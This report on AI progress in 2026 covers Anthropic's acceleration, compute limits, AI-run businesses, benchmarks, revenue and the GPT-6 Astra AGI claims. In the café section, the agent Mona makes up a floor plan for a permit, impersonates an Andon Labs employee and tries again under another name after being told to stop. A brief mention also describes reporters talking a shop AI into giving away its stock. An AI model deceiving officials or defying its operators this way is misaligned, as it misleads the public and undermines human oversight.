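Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos release, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then comparing their slopes. Mythos raised the later slope sharply, and Wiblin called the graph the most shocking in the hundreds of pages released with the model.

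If Mythos had started a feedback loop, later models should have kept pulling away from the old trend. But in July, after Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for months, Wiblin described capabilities as having jumped and then flattened out. The model's size is a simpler explanation for the jump. According to leaked material, Mythos was in a new tier above Opus, until then Anthropic's largest. A larger model usually scores higher, but moving up a tier gives a one-time gain.

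However, July was too early to rule out a loop, because researchers have to find an improvement, test it and include it in a training run before it can raise a new model's score.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The estimate took unreleased models into account, so the acceleration had outlasted the jump in spring. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR also "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A larger model may still explain the spring jump, but it is a poor explanation for the whole year's acceleration.

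Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. One possible reason the 1.4 figure is lower is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The acceleration Epoch AI found across the industry in 2024 began when AI was doing very little research.

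OpenAI has the most direct evidence that AI is starting to contribute ideas as well as labour. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its researchers credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also found that leading agents struggle with research that has no fixed goal. Its authors call the finding tentative and acknowledge that they were already known as sceptics of recursive self-improvement.

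AI has probably made research at Anthropic considerably faster. Nobody has yet shown that the gains compound, because a one-off speed-up would also produce a single increase in the slope of Anthropic's index. If the gains do compound, the index should rise faster in 2027 than it did in 2026. A continued rise at about twice the old rate would mean that AI had sped up research without each gain speeding up the next.

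Saturated benchmarks could make the results of that test less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Training a model for benchmarks at later stages can't improve it. But Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

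Anthropic's public statements have also understated how much AI speeds up its research, though readers might expect a company's own figures to exaggerate. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure considered plausible. METR used numbers in that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator.

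Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to look capable, but its own early-warning threshold for automated research gave it a reason to report less automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. Because company reports could err in either direction, discounting them all by the same amount would not correct the errors. The figures are most useful for tracking change within one company over time, as long as it keeps the same definitions.

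### Would a shortage of chips hold back automated researchers?

A company with a million automated researchers would still need computers to run their experiments. In the formula, time spent waiting for an experiment is in the part that faster coding does not shorten. OpenAI calls computing power "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power going to Astra-class models had fallen by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, making up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI evidently already had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

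The opposing argument is that good researchers learn more from each experiment. They catch mistakes before a run starts, abandon bad runs early and test ideas on small models first. AI can also get more work out of the same chips, as in Anthropic's test of speeding up a training program. The argument is consistent with METR's finding that no bottleneck was holding Anthropic back.

How much AI can speed up overall progress depends on where that progress comes from. By one rough estimate, three-fifths of past progress came from more computing power and two-fifths from better algorithms. If so, making algorithms improve twice as fast would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve 3.5 times as fast. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration would mean that AI had made algorithms improve nearly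 three times as fast. If METR is right, scarce chips have not yet prevented a large speed-up.

The supply of chips could become a tighter limit once AI companies can no longer grow by taking chips from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together were probably using less than half, which leaves them room to expand for a few years. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to limit automated researchers towards the end of the decade than in 2027, when they would arrive under the most aggressive forecasts.

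## AI managers of a café and a shop, and other evidence from ordinary work

While AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, AI managers were losing money on a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. These two businesses are some of the strongest evidence that AGI has not yet arrived. Running a small shop doesn't take rare talent, but the manager has to deal with suppliers, officials, staff and customers, and no program can score the work.

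Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies AI safety, opened both businesses in spring 2026.

### The café in Stockholm

An AI agent called Mona manages the café. Baristas make the coffee and get instructions from Mona through a messaging service. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

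Mona was good at setting up the café. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also advertised for a barista, stating in the first line that an AI was hiring, and interviewed applicants by voice over Zoom. About 30 people applied, some with PhDs, and Mona chose a man who had made coffee for four years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

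Mona did much worse at running the café day to day. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. On some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a 5 a.m. delivery when nobody was there to unlock the door.

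Mona was sometimes worse than careless. Wiblin recounts that it made up the floor plan in its application for outdoor seating and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When Andon Labs told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

By Wiblin's figures, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Nextgov/FCW gives a starting sum of about $28,000, counted from mid-March, a month before the café opened. Much of the money went on one-time set-up costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), so the fall exaggerates the café's running losses. But the café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days the AI's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

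### The shop in San Francisco

The shop's manager, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, hired the staff, and chose the prices, opening hours and stock, which includes books, candles and games.

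The balance fell from $94,000 at opening to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. By September it was between $60,000 and $62,000, so it was falling more slowly. But according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, the shop had taken in only about $25,000 and had used about $26,000 of AI computing, so it would have lost money even if the stock, rent and staff had been free. The AI cost more than $5,000 a month, which is not far from what a human manager might earn. Redwood's finding that AI costs about 3% as much as a person came from software tasks and clearly does not hold here.

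Luna also managed its staff poorly. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

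The human staff may do more of the managing than the experiment suggests. One clerk told a reporter, "It's almost like I'm running the store," as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna's plan was for customers to ask for every price by telephone, but the staff overruled it and put up price labels.

However, Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model. Most new cafés run by people also close within a few years, and Andon Labs had no matching businesses with human managers for comparison, so the losses alone are weak evidence about AI. The mistakes are stronger evidence, because an ordinary person managing a café would know that it had no stove.

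AI has done better with a simpler business. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, with help from Andon Labs. The first attempt, with a single agent, lost money, so Anthropic added better tools and a second AI as its manager. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted people could do much better. His company has since begun offering its software to other businesses, so he has an interest in saying so. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters had talked an AI running a similar shop into giving away its entire stock. But if Petersson is right, AI can now run a business about as well as people can when it has few products, no permits to obtain and no staff to manage.

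### From single tasks to a month of work

Four other tests fall between mathematics, where a computer can check every step, and running a real café. Wiblin gives these results for them:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Complete well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | The best models beat professionals about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
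| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $1,000 at the end (mid-2025) | About $10,000 |
| AI Village | Carry out real projects, such as raising money or organising an event | Models forgot what they were doing and people had to step in | Over the whole project, $2,000 raised for charity and 23 people at an event in a park |
| AA-Briefcase | Do a month of work in a field such as product management, using thousands of disorganised files | None (new test) | Claude Fable 5 completed everything in a task about 3% of the time |

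On OpenAI's GDPval, the gap between models and people has closed. People graded the first answers and AI graded the later ones, perhaps more leniently. But less than a year earlier the AI graders had also preferred the human answers, so the models must have improved a lot. GDPval is limited, though, because its tasks specify what to produce, while in most jobs people have to work out part of that for themselves.

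Vending-Bench 2's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000, still about six times what the models make. The models seldom look for the most profitable overall strategy, as a sensible person would. The scores are hard to compare, though, because developers have trained some recent models to behave more ethically, and those models avoid the ruthless tactics that lead to high scores.

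The AI Village has no score, and its projects have changed too often for a fair comparison over time. The models no longer get hopelessly lost, but they spend too much time planning and too little carrying out the plans.

The 3% score on AA-Briefcase may make the models look less capable than they are. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. At 95%, it would meet all of them 36% of the time. So a low score of this kind can rise quickly, but until it does, somebody has to find the parts that the AI got wrong.

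### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

These results fit the argument that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards teaches models mainly to do checkable work. A manager's decision may take months to show its effects, and even then nobody may know whether it was right. Luna priced a book at $48 when the printed price was $25. If the book doesn't sell, the cause may be the price, the choice of book, or a lack of customers. A developer would struggle to turn that outcome into a useful reward.

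If skills in mathematics and code carry over only weakly to other work, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre shopkeeper for years. If they carry over strongly, more training in those two areas might be enough to produce a good shopkeeper. Wiblin could not find a public measurement of how strongly they carry over, although the AI companies may have measured it privately.

The progress on GDPval is some evidence that skills carry over, because a program can't check most professional work. But companies can also train models against marking guides written by paid experts, so the gains may come from direct practice. Models can also practise in simulations, but they risk learning strategies that don't work in reality. For example, the best strategy in Vending-Bench 2 includes haggling suppliers down until the stock is almost free. A model that learned this strategy would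 do badly with real suppliers.

### Learning on the job

A second argument is that models lack continual learning, the ability to learn from experience as people do. Training sets a model's parameters, and its daily work does not change them. A model can keep notes, but it can use them only by reading them into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

Andon Labs blames Mona's repeated purchases on its limited context window. Once the record of an order drops out of the window, Mona may place the same order again. The attendance policy was still in Luna's stored memory, but Luna did not look it up. A larger context window would help with Mona's problem but not necessarily with Luna's.

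Mona did respond to some feedback. It stopped having sandwiches made in advance after the barista explained that they went bad. But the biggest change the barista noticed came when Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mona then began checking the stock down to the last box and asking why customers had not bought cinnamon buns. A new model can have better general skills, but it starts without the knowledge of this café that a person would have built up by working there.

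Events in late 2025 are the best reply to both arguments. Many people in the industry had been saying that AI could not do significant jobs until it learned continually, became 100 times more reliable or had a fundamentally new design. Within two months, programmers were using Claude to build whole apps and games from a single short request, leaving it to work unsupervised for 10 to 20 hours. As far as Wiblin knew, nobody had overcome any of the supposed obstacles.

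The agents' success shows that agents can be useful without continual learning. It is weaker evidence that AGI could do without it, because their projects were well specified and lasted only hours or days. Running a café is open-ended, and its manager has to remember what went wrong months earlier.

### Is the gap narrowing?

In Wiblin's summary, AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy tasks. But AI has also been improving at clean tasks, and nobody has a measure that shows which improvement is faster.

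The tests have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to decide which gains are larger. On GDPval, the best models went from winning 40% of comparisons to more than 95%. On Vending-Bench 2, their final balance grew tenfold, but it is still a sixth of what the designers expect from a good human player. METR's time horizons have a common unit, but only for tasks that software can score. METR found in November that models were also improving at hard-to-score tasks, but that does not show whether they are catching up.

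A fair test would have to compare several similar shops, some managed by people and some by AI, and repeat the comparison with each generation of models. With only one café and one shop, luck and location could hide a real improvement. Even so, Wiblin says a profit at either would be very strong evidence that AGI is close. Because so many human-run cafés fail, a profit should change a forecast much more than another loss would.

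### Revenue and productivity

Economic data cover far more work than these experiments. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of $47 billion. A securities filing in November put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Growth from the previous quarter had slowed to 47%, but even that pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year, and forecasters had expected much less.

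Customers evidently find AI valuable, because the company is growing while charging more for answers than they cost to produce. Wiblin reports that its gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, also rose by about 50% in the months after December 2025, although computing power normally gets cheaper.

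AI has had much less effect on the economy as a whole. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or by about 0.6% if the accompanying stock-market boom is included. Those gains come from spending on AI and rising share prices, not from AI doing people's work. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

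These two sets of figures are far apart, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year. If customers were using all of it to replace labour at 3% of the human cost, they would be replacing more than $2 trillion of work a year, or about 7% of US output. A change that large would be hard to miss, even with some of those customers abroad. Much of the spending must therefore go on failed attempts, work that people still have to check, or things that nobody would have paid a person to do.

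Small productivity gains are good evidence that AI is not yet doing most cognitive work, but weaker evidence about when it will. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the gains could be small in 2026 whether AGI is three years away or thirty. High revenue does not show that AGI is near either, because a very good programming tool could bring in that much money and still be unable to run a café.

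## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that the AGI era had begun

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, at a press briefing that he ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test. The main evidence was Astra's score on a set of unfamiliar games, which was a real advance, but whether it amounts to AGI depends on the criterion.

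### What the executives said

Brockman's own claims were more hesitant than most of the headlines. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there" but reports that he left readers to decide for themselves. He was vaguer still before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he thought most people's threshold for AGI would fall around Astra, perhaps at the model before it or the one after.

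OpenAI did not make the claim in its written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which is about test results and uses. Sam Altman, the company's head, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview released two days earlier. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

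Huang did not share these doubts and said that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would follow. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the day of Huang's reply, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

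Huang had already said in March of that year that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* According to TechSpot, he pointed then to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. That spring, the leading models scored almost nothing on the games that Astra later mastered. Since Huang said the same thing before and after such a large improvement, his statement is very weak evidence that the improvement produced AGI.

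### How the ARC-AGI-3 games work

ARC-AGI-3 is the successor to the two sets of grid puzzles that had tested o3 and later models. ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The 135 games require only the basic knowledge that ARC Prize had assumed in the earlier tests, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*.

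ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, when the testers also let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved, and another program to compare its predictions with what happened. A human player has to make the same discoveries in some form, since nothing on the screen explains what a patrol is.

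ARC Prize scores players on how few actions they take as well as on whether they finish. Otherwise a program could do well by trying everything until something worked. To set a standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because the standard leaves out anyone who failed to finish a level, it is somewhat harder to beat than a typical person's performance. eWeek reported that every tester solved every game on the first try, but ARC Prize claims only that people can solve all the games.

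In spring, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored zero. By September, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize then tested Astra in two ways, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

### Why Astra has two scores

A game takes many turns, so a model has to carry what it has learned from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, called the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the earlier parts of a long conversation.

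ARC Prize ran each set-up with different amounts of reasoning. These are some of the scores, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning mattered far more than increasing its reasoning effort, and it also saved money. On the games Astra solved both with and without its earlier reasoning, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast when it kept that reasoning, because it did not have to work things out again. More reasoning effort often made a run cheaper too, probably because a model that thinks less wastes more turns.

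The standard set-up is for comparing models. Every developer's model gets the same minimal interface, so the fair comparison between Astra and its predecessor is 62.7% against 7.8%. The more common comparison was 99.9% against 7.8%, which mixes the two set-ups. OpenAI printed those figures side by side in its announcement, with a footnote about the different settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a task.)

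The higher score is more suitable for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Next Web's headline goes too far, since ARC Prize says the adapter keeps the model's own thoughts and supplies no knowledge of the games. But other models can also gain from better software. Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, so Astra's lead over its rivals may be smaller than the gap between their standard scores. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

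With its reasoning kept and its effort at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize thought that an AI might eventually finish the games but would need much more exploration than a person. It found instead that once a leading model understood how a game worked, the model usually played about as efficiently as people do.

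This is better evidence of progress than another high score would be, because sceptics had identified slow learning from experience as one of the main weaknesses, and ARC Prize had predicted that it would last. Astra was still more expensive than people, who received about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Astra's run cost $18,817, which is about $139 a game if it covered all 135 games and more if it covered fewer. Even $139 is about eight times what a person received for a completed game.

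### A major step, but not AGI

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test consists of small games in which the same action always has the same effect and each level has a fixed goal. A café manager has none of these advantages. A supplier may not deliver, and nothing marks the point at which the manager has succeeded.

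Astra's other results were more mixed. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI reported scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for the model it replaced and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, scoring 57.2% to Fable's 65%. It was well ahead on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, with 97.6%, and on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, with 72.6%. It took about half as long as its predecessor on OSWorld. If AGI means having a broad range of abilities, these figures give no clear reason to call Astra the first.

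OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it. The Next Web reports that Fortune found the changes by comparing archived copies. The published rate of false statements by Astra on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The dispute is a reason to rely on results from outside testers such as ARC Prize, which published both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores itself. However, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) and a post by François Chollet give the standard score as 66%, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%.

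### Seven criteria for AGI

The AGI Society, a group of researchers who have studied AGI since before it became a popular subject, compared Astra with the proposed tests for AGI. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that Astra had not been directly tested on many of the proposed abilities. Seven criteria come up most often in the debate.

Two of them are the definition in OpenAI's charter and Chollet's definition based on learning, both discussed earlier. A third is the Turing test. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI already existed. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offered a score based on human abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have a bet on whether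 AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

| Criterion | What the AI must do | How Astra compares | Tested on Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Strong at many computer tasks, less so when working unaided | No test covers the whole criterion |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Matches people at unfamiliar games | For games only |
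| DeepMind's levels | For "Competent AGI", match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Arguable | No fixed test exists |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability | The 2025 paper gave GPT-5 57% | OpenAI gave no score at launch |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do eight of ten tasks | One close to met, one partly met, others open | Not as a set |
| Turing test | Pass for a person in conversation | Earlier GPT models passed a short version | No |
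| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of tasks, including some it was not trained for | Meets it, as did models in 2023 | No particular test required |

**Economically valuable work.** OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If that includes nursing and building houses, no model without a body can qualify. OpenAI's launch results do not show whether Astra outperforms humans even at computer work, because OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

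TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch tables omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test comparing AI with professionals on economic work. When Artificial Analysis ran a test weighted by economic value, Astra scored roughly 80 points below its predecessor on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, that gap means judges would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time. Astra gained a similar amount on long projects, so it was not worse at all professional work.

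AI may already outperform people at most well-specified computer tasks, as Claude Fable 5's results on GDPval suggest. The requirement that AGI be autonomous is harder to meet. A month after Astra's launch, without human help, OpenAI's own agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them.

Another difficulty with the charter is that what counts as economically valuable can change. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that it depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. It also depends on AI, because work that AI makes very cheap becomes a smaller part of the economy, and the remaining valuable work is increasingly what AI can't do. Under a strict reading of the charter, AI could therefore take over one occupation after another without qualifying as AGI.

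**Efficient learning.** ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra came close to human efficiency in the games. But "any skill" includes managing employees and telling whether a customer is annoyed, which take months of practice with unclear feedback. The test also counts only the experience a model gets during a game. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first took up the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. On that view, a fair measure of efficiency would include training, and Astra would do very badly.

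DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates how many things a system can do separately from how well it does them. A general system is "Emerging" if it at least equals an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the median of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everybody. The paper classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023. Astra is at least that, and on well-specified tasks it would rank much higher. Whether it is Competent overall depends on which tasks are counted, and DeepMind deliberately did not fix a list, so the scale can help describe the disagreement but can't settle it.

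*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the business research firm Forrester, argues that Astra has only just reached AGI. It accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The criticism has some force, since few people who used the term in 2015 would have expected a model that sets records in mathematics to fall short of it. But a model can be far above the median at mathematics and far below it at running a shop, whereas "barely" suggests that it is slightly above the median at everything.

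Hendrycks and colleagues tested AI models for human abilities, drawing on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. They gave equal weight to ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the ability that Andon Labs' café manager most obviously lacked.

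This is the most exact of the seven criteria, and it could be the most useful for tracking progress because it shows which abilities are missing. The total score is easier to misread than the scores for each area. A model with full marks in nine areas and a zero for long-term memory would score 90%, but an employer would not consider someone who forgot every previous week to be 90% as capable as other employees. Astra can write notes and search them later, which may deserve some credit for memory. The results OpenAI published at launch include no tests of hearing or of learning that lasts for weeks.

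Marcus and Brundage's list has ten tasks. Four of them are following the plot of a new film, doing the same for a novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. An AI would also have to learn almost any new video game within hours, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The last three tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

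Astra has come closest on the proofs. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI used it to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, and Claude has since formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about new video games, but commercial games are much larger and more complicated. The writing tasks require an AI to succeed reliably rather than occasionally.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and hardly anybody has won a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Because an AI has to manage eight of the ten tasks, it would need to succeed at at least one of these three, which almost no individual could do. That bar is too high for a test of ordinary human ability, but it is closer to a definition of AGI that asks AI to do nearly all human cognitive work, since that work includes writing great novels.

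**Conversation.** The AGI Society could cite Turing test results only for earlier GPT models. In the best-known experiment, published by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a particular personality, and much less often without that instruction. A two-hour version with expert judges, like the one in the Metaculus question, would be harder. GPT-4.5 could not have run a café or solved the ARC-AGI-3 games, so passing the short version was not enough for AGI in the sense of doing people's work.

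**General since 2023.** Agüera y Arcas, who said "We got AGI when we started to have language," argues that people have confused generality with skill. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general even though they could barely write. Predicting the next word in any text requires some knowledge of almost everything, so a model that learns to do it can attempt tasks that nobody trained it for.

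This is consistent, and it fits the original contrast between general AI and programs that could only play chess. But if AGI arrived by 2023 with models that failed at most work, nobody can infer from its arrival when AI will be able to do that work. People who accept his definition need another word for what the forecasts are about.

The criteria also need to apply to a single system. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but Astra had not found the proof. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. A company might reasonably reply that customers don't care how many models are involved if the whole product works. In that case, the whole product has to meet the criteria, and nobody had tested such a product on most of them by the time Brockman spoke.

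### When AGI was worth money

For almost seven years, OpenAI had a practical reason to define AGI. Its agreements gave Microsoft, its largest backer, rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was achieved. Willison (2026) follows this clause from beginning to end in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but lawyers could not easily apply the definition because it was unclear exactly which work counted or how far ahead of people an AI had to be. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI the power to end Microsoft's rights under the contract.

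In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The documents were not public, so this account rests on what reporters saw.

A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something else. A company could make $100 billion from an excellent programming tool that could do nothing else. It could also build an AI as capable as any person and make no profit because competition from similar systems had driven down the price. The definition did protect Microsoft from an early announcement, but the phrase "ability to generate" left room for argument, since OpenAI could have claimed that a system was able to make the money before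 it had made any.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI could still declare it, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the procedure had not changed.

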